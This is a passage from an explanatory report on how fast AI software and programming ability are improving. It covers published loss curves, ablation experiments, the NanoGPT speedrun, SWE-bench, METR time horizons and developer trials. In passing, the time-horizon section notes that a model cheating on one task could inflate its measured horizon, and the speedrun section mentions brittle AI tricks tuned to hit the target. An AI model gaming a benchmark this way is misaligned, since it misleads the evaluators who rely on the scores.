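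Some of the measured gain in software may also come from better data. DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years after GPT-2, so if software efficiency grew tenfold each year, the later model's software would be nearly a million times as efficient. Epoch AI finds that hard to believe, because the two designs are not so different. Beren Millidge argues that most of the gain came from data, as laboratories moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered and often machine-written text aimed at the tasks they cared about. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion in one year.

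Automatic programming could supply some kinds of better data more easily than others. A coding agent could write a better filter for web pages, or a program that generates exercises and checks the answers. It can't so easily replace a chemist whom an AI laboratory pays to write down how chemists solve problems. Part of the measured software progress therefore comes from buying human knowledge, and that part is little evidence of how much a better programmer could achieve.

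Distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one, causes a similar problem. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT with 3% of the training compute, an apparent gain of more than 30 times. But BERT had to be trained first, and training both models took 103% of BERT's compute. Phi-2's low figure in the table above has the same flaw, because it leaves out the compute used to train GPT-3.5, which generated part of Phi-2's training text. Distillation greatly reduces the compute needed to reach a capability that someone else already has, so it helps followers catch up faster, but it doesn't directly help anyone reach a capability first.

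Post-training is everything done to a model after it has learned to predict text, especially reinforcement learning. The estimates only partly cover it, because companies rarely publish how much compute it uses. Software progress looks too fast if an estimate ignores that compute, and too slow if it leaves out the improvement from post-training. Post-training has contributed a growing share of progress since the reasoning models of late 2024, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering.

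### The loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published

A company can avoid several of these problems because it knows its own compute and earlier software. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes the natural calculation with invented numbers. A company trains its 2025 model with 10^25 operations and its 2026 model with 3 × 10^25. From its records of how the 2025 methods improved with compute, it calculates that those methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the 2026 model, so the software gain is a little over 3 times. Some new methods work better with more compute, so part of this gain would not have appeared at 10^25 operations.

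No company has published that calculation, but late in 2026 two companies published the loss of their base models (models before any reinforcement learning). OpenAI was first. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes loss as a shared measure for deciding when laboratories should slow down. The paper's log-perplexity is the same as pretraining loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to compute it. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over the text.

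The text matters, because a model can predict anything it has memorised. OpenAI used its own internal code, and its staff had explained in an interview quoted in *GPT 4.5* that they know it isn't on the internet. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the values. Taking the exponential turns them back into a typical probability for the correct token:

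| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | First groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further transformative capabilities, which OpenAI expects |

Most tokens in a program are easy to guess, so even a large difference in ability can produce a rise as small as the one from 40% to 47%. The improvement presumably lies largely in the few tokens that require understanding what the code does.

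*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), published by the AI evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster. A fall from 0.91 to 0.80 would take five years at the earlier rate and eight and a half months at the later one. METR estimates that the ratio between the rates could be anywhere from 4 to 10, depending on how one fits the lines. Under standard scaling laws, one would expect a slowdown, because each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before.

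The loss fell unevenly during the slow period. Going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 lowered it by 0.08, more than three years' worth at the fitted rate. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that little then changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The break in February 2026 is partly the end of this standstill.

The standstill may be partly an artefact of measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer cuts the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token carries more information, and a model that predicts the code equally well gets a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. That difference is larger than two years of change on the earlier trend, and it is unclear whether OpenAI corrected for it. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of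 the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but considers it possible because there was little test text. A different tokenizer can't explain the fall within 2026 unless OpenAI changed it again.

Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's curve on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling during the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies use different test texts, so their loss levels aren't comparable.

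Neither curve separates software gains from hardware gains, so Raschka would like to see OpenAI's plot redrawn with training compute on the horizontal axis. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that led the field, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in 2022, at about 2 × 10^25. By those figures, training compute per model grew less than fivefold in about four years, while chip sales grew far more.

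This is stronger evidence for software than any of the fitted equations, because Kaplan knows the compute and outsiders have to guess it. He also said that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high. An outsider who believes a model used 3 × 10^26 operations when it used 10^26 misses a factor of 3 in software efficiency, so the observational estimates of software progress may be too low for the latest models. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible if most of the new chips went to experiments and to running models for customers instead of to larger training runs.

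### Explanations for the fall in 2026

One explanation for OpenAI's faster progress is that AI systems now help build their successors. The timing fits, because coding agents had become much more capable by early 2026. But OpenAI's own post suggests that most of this effect is still to come. It says that a rush of advances in pretraining, like the one AI brought to mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

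In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) argues that ordinary human research is enough to explain the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026 it had a model called Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research producing results at once. GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later, which was long enough for another large training run of three to four months. On this view, OpenAI fixed whatever had been going wrong, combined two years of accumulated ideas, and then used the chips it had bought in the meantime for a series of larger runs.

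A rough calculation shows that this could be enough. Experiments DeepMind published in 2022 suggest that the removable part of the loss shrinks with about the 0.15 power of compute. If OpenAI's code behaves the same way, going from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 7 times the effective compute if the lowest possible loss is 0.3, 21 times if it is 0.5, and 80 times if it is 0.6. Two years of missed progress, at 3 times a year for software and 2.5 times for chips, come to a factor of 56. So unless the lowest possible loss is high, OpenAI could have made the whole jump by catching up, without unusually fast research.

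This doesn't rule out AI assistance, since agents may well have helped to fix the training problems or combine the accumulated ideas. AI's contribution is also hard to isolate at Anthropic, where METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of a recent speed-up. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers get more done will also buy more compute for their experiments. In his model, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling effective labour alone speeds up progress by only 1.46 times, and doubling the pace requires twice the experimental compute too. After accounting for the added compute, he puts AI's share of the speed-up below half.

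The explanations lead to different predictions for 2027. If OpenAI was catching up, its loss should soon fall more slowly again, because a company can use up a backlog of ideas and spare chips only once. If AI assistance is the main cause, the loss should keep falling at the new rate or faster, since the assistants keep improving. OpenAI already has an internal model with a lower loss than GPT-6.2, but one more point within the same year is consistent with either explanation. Publishing the training compute for the 13 models would help more, because it would at least distinguish renewed scaling from the other two causes.

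### Why capability indices show a different break

Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one scale, nor METR's own index began to rise faster in February 2026, although test scores should also have sped up then if lower loss means a more capable model. The ECI did begin to rise faster in September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI finds that the best score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason.

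This is partly because reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, so it hardly affects the base model's loss. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives figures from Kaplan's post. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3, but scored 137 against o3's 149. The exact gaps are uncertain because the companies' test set-ups differed, but loss clearly misses something important if it ranks GPT-4.5 above o3.

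The breaks also come at different times for different companies. In a comment on the METR assessment, nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, argues that the change in 2024 was really a change at OpenAI, which then led the field. Anthropic's models sped up only in late 2025:

| Measure | Company | Time of the break | Change in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | OpenAI | 2024 | about 2 times |
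| ECI | Anthropic | late 2025 | about 2 times |
| Pretraining loss | OpenAI | February 2026 | about 7 times (4 to 10) |

Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up in 2024, because the agents were not yet good enough. So nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's speed-up a year later was the same one-off gain from large-scale reinforcement learning. This is a serious objection to attributing Anthropic's speed-up to AI assistance, though two similar-looking changes can have different causes.

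None of this explains why a sudden improvement in OpenAI's base models did not show up in the indices. METR researchers proposed an explanation in a research note on December 5, 2026, summarised in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Models also differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer, and both indices let them write a lot. The shares of OpenAI's progress that come from better base models and from better use of these extra tokens may have changed over time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an index rose 14 points in 2025, 2 from better base models and 12 from better use of extra tokens. If base models contribute 9 points in 2026 and extra tokens only 5, the index still rises by 14 and doesn't show the sudden improvement in the base models.

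METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a kind of note that gets less review than its reports. The hypothesis requires one source of progress to slow down just as the other speeds up, which would be an odd coincidence if the two were unrelated. They may be related, because researchers and chips that OpenAI moves back to pretraining are no longer available for reinforcement learning.

An earlier result from Epoch AI fits the idea. Epoch looked for the 2024 break in four measures and found it in all but one, WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning tasks on which a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. If METR is right, tests that limit how much a model can write should show little change in 2024 and a clear jump among OpenAI's models in 2026. OpenAI could check this in a few days by running its old and new models with the same short limit on their answers.

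## Training experiments on where efficiency gains come from

Companies' finished models differ in design, data and size, so comparing them rarely shows which change saved compute. An ablation experiment can isolate one change. Researchers train a model with and without an improvement, keep everything else the same, and compare the compute each version needs to reach the same loss. Repeating the comparison at several sizes shows whether the saving changes as models grow.

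### Old and new designs trained side by side

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the main changes in language models since 2012 by swapping the components of a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters for older ones, one at a time. Most swaps made little difference. Newer schedules for the size of the training steps saved less than 5%. A newer activation function (the simple formula that each unit of the network applies) gave a 17% gain, and a newer way of marking word order gave 44%. The largest gains, each a little under a factor of 2, came from a better rule for adjusting the parameters and from moving the step that keeps the network's internal numbers in a steady range.

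The separate gains also overlapped. Multiplying the gains from four of the changes predicts that a transformer with all four reversed would need 3.4 times as much compute as the modern one. That transformer, which is close to the original 2017 design, needed only 1.33 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run far worse than it did in a Model T. Combining the gains reported in separate papers will therefore overestimate progress.

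They then compared the transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), the standard design for language before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, whereas a transformer can look back at every earlier token directly. The models had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and the training runs used about 10^13 to 10^18 operations. The two gaps mentioned earlier, 6.3 times at about 10^15 operations and 26 times at 3 × 10^16, come from these runs.

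The gap widens because added compute helps the transformer more than the LSTM. On the fitted curves, ten times the compute removes about 19% of the transformer's removable loss but only 14% of the LSTM's. The 2017-style transformer improves at nearly the same rate as the modern one, so the later changes to its components help about equally at every size tested. The transformer is a scale-dependent improvement, meaning that its benefit grows with the compute used in training.

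Gundlach and colleagues calculated that another efficiency gain grows with scale. In 2020, OpenAI researchers advised developers to spend most of their extra compute on making models larger. DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022 showed that the amount of training text should grow as fast as the model. According to the formula in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, following the newer advice cuts the compute needed by a factor of only about 1.2 at 10^20 operations, but about 7 at 10^23.

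Extending all these curves to 2 × 10^23 operations, which the paper takes as the compute frontier of 2025, gives a total gain of 21,400 times over the LSTM:

| Change | Gain at 2 × 10^23 operations |
|---|---|
| LSTM to 2017-style transformer | 846 times |
| Chinchilla's balance of model size and text | almost 10 times |
| Everything else in the comparison | about 2.5 times |

Two ideas account for about 13 of the 14.4 doublings in efficiency, or 91%. For 2012 to 2023, the same method gives a total efficiency gain of 6,930 times, about a third of the 22,000 times that Ho and colleagues inferred from published results. Better data and tokenizers could explain the remaining factor of about 3.

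### How one idea can look like many

Picture a graph with training compute along the bottom, each step to the right being ten times more, and a test score up the side. The line for an old method rises 10 points per step. A new method's line meets it at 10^18 operations, where both score 20, and from there rises 15 points per step. Now suppose that a laboratory adopts the new method, invents nothing further, and trains with ten times as much compute every year:

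| Year | Compute (FLOP) | Score with the new method | Compute the old method would need (FLOP) | Measured software gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^19 | 35 | 3.2 × 10^19 | 3.2 times |
| 2 | 10^20 | 50 | 10^21 | 10 times |
| 3 | 10^21 | 65 | 3.2 × 10^22 | 32 times |
| 4 | 10^22 | 80 | 10^24 | 100 times |

An analyst who compares each year's model with the old method concludes that software efficiency more than triples every year, even though the software never changed. The gain would have stayed at 3.2 if the laboratory had kept its compute at 10^19. It would also have been 3.2 in every row if the new line had been parallel to the old one and 5 points higher.

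The choice of comparison matters just as much with real designs. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern transformers that share the same mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network works on each token. As compute grows at its historical rate, these models appear to become 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of 2.

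Part of what people count as software progress therefore appears only with more hardware. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) reports that the gain of 21,400 times would have been only 155 times if compute had stayed at 10^18 operations. That is about half as many doublings, and most of those still come from the transformer. More chips alone would not have been enough, since developers who had kept the LSTM would have needed thousands of times more compute than anyone used. The estimates of effective compute in the previous section multiply software gains by hardware gains, which wrongly assumes, for these two ideas, that each would have happened without the other. Past rates of software progress are also, for this reason, a poor guide to what AI researchers, human or machine, could achieve on a fixed stock of chips.

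More compute can also make a good idea easier to recognise. The fitted lines for the LSTM and the transformer meet at around 10^13 operations, so a researcher limited to experiments of that size might have seen no reason to switch. Forethought argues that by 2026 even a badly built transformer would have beaten an LSTM so clearly that nobody could have missed it for long.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

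The largest experiments used about 10^18 operations, so the figure for 2025 requires extending the curves by five orders of magnitude. The LSTM curve has to be extended further because its runs stayed under 10^17 operations, according to Epoch AI. Even the factor of 26 relies on the fitted curve, since an LSTM would have needed about 8 × 10^17 operations to match the transformer at that point. Over such distances, small errors in the slopes greatly change the estimate. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, holding the results at 10^16 operations fixed, the estimated total for 2023 ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. The two scale-dependent changes made up most of the total across that range, so that finding depends less on the exact slopes than the total does.

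The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. Turning off one setting that older training recipes recommended lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Other settings might narrow the gap with transformers further or alter how it changes with scale. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs, so a company could quite cheaply repeat them at a far larger scale.

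Some of the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues treated as fixed may also grow with scale. They took their factor of 2 for mixture of experts from other papers. Forethought cites one later study that estimates a 7-fold gain at 10^22 operations and another that estimates a 20-fold gain at 10^20. The two estimates differ widely, but both studies find that the gain increases with compute. The benefit of data filtering may instead shrink with scale. Forethought describes a study in which filtering helped when compute was scarce but became harmful when there was enough of it.

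The experiments did not vary the training data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) partly fills this gap with an experiment that combined model designs from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an openly published model, with datasets from 2019 to 2025. The datasets ranged from about nine billion tokens of web pages linked on Reddit to far larger collections filtered by a program trained to predict which text improves a model. Better data contributed more than better model designs, although the essay warns against concluding that the work on models hardly mattered. This result can be reconciled with the findings of Gundlach and colleagues because the essay's comparison begins in 2019, when the transformer had already replaced the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues also found small gains from most later changes to the transformer.

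The experiments also leave out post-training, and nobody has measured how its benefits vary with scale. Reinforcement learning can only reward successes, so a small model that never solves a task learns nothing from attempting it. Forethought thinks the gains from reinforcement learning therefore depend on scale, but finds no conclusive evidence.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The model has 124 million parameters, like the smallest GPT-2, and must reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text. Contestants can change almost everything else, and each record builds on the published code of the one before. Because the chips stay the same, the contest shows what people can gain without larger training runs.

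Training time in the NanoGPT speedrun fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to three minutes by January 2025. It then stayed there for about half a year, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. By March 2026 it was down to 86 seconds. The latest record included here is from June 2026, when Wang (2026) reported a time of 77.34 seconds, 35 times as fast as at the start.

Much of this speedup came from research done elsewhere. In April, METR (2026) sorted the first 77 records by where their ideas came from. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adapted techniques another 3 times, and ideas invented in the contest 1.6 times. One record saved 30% essentially by switching to a newly released library.

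The contest's pace is therefore much faster than the field's. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up by one of the researchers behind the LSTM experiments, measures from GPT-2's training in 2019 and finds an efficiency gain of about 1.6 times a year. That nearly matches the rate the LSTM experiments imply for models trained with 10^18 operations and is well below the usual estimates for leading models. Almost all of the time saved in the contest came from doing fewer operations, and better use of the chips added only about 10%.

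Compute doesn't seem to have held the contestants back. Two of the most prolific told METR (2026) that they had each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records, and one said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." They spent most of their time on ideas that failed. METR estimates that each further 1% reduction in training time takes about 16 hours of skilled work, and that this figure hardly changed while the record fell from three minutes to one and a half. So progress on a model this small is limited by ideas and skilled work rather than compute, but this may not hold for leading models, whose researchers can't test ideas in a couple of minutes.

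### Records set by AI systems

By April 2026 the official history credited AI systems with four records, each shared with a person. The systems were Hiverge, Locus, Aster and Station, all built specifically for research or optimisation. METR judged none of their ideas deep, but the ideas resembled recent human contributions, and four records are too few to show a difference between the two. Station also found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months. Another AI system, built by the company Recursive, set the record of 77.34 seconds, beating the previous one by 3%.

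The records don't include failed attempts, so METR ran its own trial, which it reported in July. It gave six models the 78th record as a starting point, with up to $10,000 and five days each. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. Two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR ran the code again, because training times vary by chance. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the ideas from the two better models, but called them "mostly fiddling with knobs". The maintainer rejected others as brittle, such as freezing part of the model just before it reached the target loss.

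METR also calculated the budget at which human labour would have achieved the same speed-up. This came to $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5, so people were still the better buy for any larger project. That result dated quickly. In August, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reported 153 runs by 18 models on a related contest, which counts training steps instead of seconds and allows changes mainly to the optimizer, the rule that adjusts the model's parameters. The models had no internet access. They began at 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600:

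| Model | Best result (steps) | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% |

The models mostly found the same ideas, and none found a fundamentally new method. The better models experimented more carefully. They repeated borderline tests, retried rejected ideas after the rest of the recipe had changed, and removed parts that had stopped helping. Weaker models dropped ideas after one unlucky run or, in one case, because of bugs in their own code. This is some evidence that research judgment is not entirely separate from programming, though a contest with a clear score and quick experiments is about the easiest place to exercise that judgment.

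### Whether small-scale gains carry over

Some speedrun tricks have carried over to larger models. Muon, an optimizer that a contestant introduced in the third record, was later used to train the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. The combined speedrun recipe also gives only slightly smaller gains on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. But *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* notes that some tricks probably work only at one size, and the contest's founder, Keller Jordan, doesn't expect all of them to scale. An adjustment tuned to reach a loss of 3.28 one second sooner may not help a model that trains for three months.

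The contest is also badly suited to discovering an architecture as important as the transformer. Because its target never changes, each record that saves operations means the next training run uses less compute. An idea that helps only in large runs would lose, so its inventor would have no reason to submit it.

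## Tests and trials of AI programming skill

The NanoGPT speedrun tests AI systems on one small program that they can read in full. Most programmers spend their time changing much larger programs that other people wrote. SWE-bench, which researchers at Princeton released in 2023, became the standard test of this kind of work.

### How SWE-bench works

SWE-bench's creators took its tasks from the history of popular open-source projects written in Python. The people who decide which changes go into such a project are its maintainers. Each task comes from a change they accepted:

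1. Find an accepted change that fixed a problem someone had reported and that came with tests.
2. Restore the code to its state before the change.
3. Run the project's tests on the code before and after the change. Some tests fail before and pass after, so they detect the problem. Others pass both times, so they can detect damage to the rest of the program.
4. Give the model the old code and the report of the problem, but not the tests. The model solves the task if its own change, called a patch, passes both sets of tests.

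Suppose someone reports that a function for averaging numbers crashes on an empty list. The first set of tests might call it with an empty list, and the second might average forty ordinary lists. Deleting the function would stop the crash but fail the second set. Epoch AI considers the set-up realistic because the model gets what a maintainer would see.

Models' scores rose from low single digits to near-perfect in two years, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Most of the recent results are for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that people checked by hand. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of these tasks are still flawed, so a perfect score would be suspicious. The correct patches are also public, and a model's training data may include them.

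One common flaw is overly strict tests. OpenAI explains that developers write tests to check one particular change, not every acceptable solution. If the accepted change made the averaging function return zero for an empty list, its tests might reject a patch that returns "no value", even if the report didn't specify which to return.

Tests can also be too lenient. In a METR study (2026), Parker Whitfill and three colleagues had four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects review 296 patches by five models, the newest from September 2025, and 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch, and they accepted only 68% of the human ones. METR therefore counted 68% as a full score, so a model would score 50% if the maintainers accepted 34% of its patches.

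On this adjusted scale, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests were not good enough to merge into the project. Many had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the reported problem. The tests rarely rejected valid patches. Maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 problems and found a valid patch for only one of those problems.

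The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because they had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after a maintainer's comments. METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the style problems that maintainers complained about. METR found that test scores had risen faster than maintainers' acceptance, by about 10 points a year, but this difference mostly disappears when only the models that led the field at their release are included. The study is therefore good evidence that passing tests overstated the quality of the code, but weak evidence that the gap was growing. The study included no models from 2026.

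### Time horizons

A SWE-bench score can't rise above 100%, and it doesn't show how much work the tasks involve. METR's time horizon is an attempt to measure programming skill on a scale with no upper limit. It is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI system completes with a given success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

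1. Pay professionals to do each task, and take the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people take one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long.
2. Run the AI system on each task six times, and score the results automatically.
3. Fit a curve that relates the system's success rate to the length of the task.
4. Read off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is logistic, which means it is S-shaped, on a scale where each doubling of task length counts as an equal step. It can be written as

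p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

where p is the probability of success, t the length of the task, h the 50% horizon and k a number that sets how steeply success falls. Suppose a system succeeds on 77% of 30-minute tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. The formula then gives (30 / h)^k = 0.23 / 0.77 for the short tasks and (480 / h)^k = 0.77 / 0.23 for the long ones. Multiplying these equations leaves 1 on the right, so h^2 = 30 × 480 = 14,400, and the horizon is 120 minutes. The same curve crosses 80% at about 24 minutes, which is a more useful figure for someone who wants to hand over work without checking it closely.

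The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time people need for a task, and agents usually finish much faster. A system's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR also warns that its human professionals were new to each task, so a two-hour task in the test may take an experienced employee who knows the code much less than two hours.

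The horizons below come from METR and Anthropic, except the one for Claude Opus 4.5, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took from METR's data file:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | 4 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 1.5 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
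| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The estimate for any single model is quite uncertain. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 2.7 to 10.4 hours, so the trend over many models is more reliable than the difference between any two.

The horizon is doubling faster than it used to. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Anthropic describes a change from about seven months to about four, which raises the horizon's growth from a factor of 3.3 a year to a factor of 8.

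Part of the increase in time horizons took less improvement than it appears to. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. A system can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to five hours. The jump from Opus 3 to Sonnet 3.7 covers most of the 2-to-30-minute range, so the growth since then is better evidence of rapid progress.

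The doubling time holds up against errors in the human times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) changed the analysis in several ways, and the doubling time always moved by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were less stable. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed raised them by 28% to 47%, because METR averages only the successful attempts. The doubling time could still be biased if METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people, because the recorded times for those tasks would then be too short compared with those for easy tasks.

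Epoch AI cautions that the recent speed-up in AI progress is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers. METR's tasks, which are mostly in software, machine learning and computer security, are also scored automatically.

### Why the newest models are hard to measure

METR says its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it had in spring 2026. Its progress report for February 2026 says most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. If a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, its success-rate curve crosses 50% at a task length for which there are no data.

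Small differences in the results then have enormous effects. Suppose a model succeeds on 95% of one-hour tasks, and that the longest tasks in the test are 20 eight-hour ones. The formula gives these horizons:

| Eight-hour tasks solved, out of 20 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 15 | 28 hours |
| 16 | 51 hours |
| 17 | 158 hours |

One more success triples the horizon. A single faulty task, or one on which the model cheats, could do the same.

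The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, but measuring how long they take people is expensive. If three people each spend 40 hours on a task and earn $100 an hour, timing that task costs $12,000. Some people will give up, and completion times may depend so heavily on what each person already knows that the average of three is unreliable.

METR published new measurements on November 20, 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. Estimating how long a task takes costs much less than timing people on it, but an estimate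 is easier to get wrong.

Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra now have a time horizon of about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. ErnestScribbler calculated that if METR's human times were all wrong by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. A 40-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. Even 17 hours is far above what any model could do in 2025.

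### Trials with experienced developers

In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial to measure directly whether AI saves people time, which none of these tests shows. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do on large open-source projects, to which they had contributed for an average of five years. The tasks were mostly bug fixes and new features of about two hours each. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid the developers $150 an hour, and they recorded their screens.

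Tasks were randomly assigned to allow AI or not, so the two groups should have been about equally hard. Tasks that allowed AI took 19% longer (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still thought it had cut it by 20%. By the trial's average, a task that took 119 minutes with AI would have taken 100 minutes without it, but the developer would have guessed about 149.

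The developers knew their projects extremely well, so the AI could add little to their understanding of the code. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions but had to read the rejected ones too. Waiting for an answer and cleaning up code can feel easier than writing it, which may be why the developers didn't notice the extra time.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 newcomers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR didn't trust these figures. Many developers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who joined held back some tasks they didn't want to do by hand. The trial therefore probably missed the tasks on which AI helps most,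 and the true saving was probably larger. METR announced in February 2026 that it would change the design.

Some developers had also begun to run several agents at once. If three agents each work for an hour while a developer checks on them in turn, it isn't clear how much of the developer's hour to count toward each task.

The 19% slowdown is almost no guide to how fast developers work with 2026 systems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of an hour and a half, and the developers mostly used it as an assistant inside an editor, whereas current agents can finish a day's work on their own. The gap between the measured times and the developers' beliefs may well have persisted, because it depends on how people judge their own time, which new models don't change. Surveys in which programmers estimate their own gains therefore need other supporting evidence.

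### Tests of AI research

Writing better AI programs takes research as well as programming. CORE-Bench tests one part of research, repeating other people's results, by giving an AI system the code and data behind a published paper. Anthropic reports that scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to near-perfect fifteen months later.

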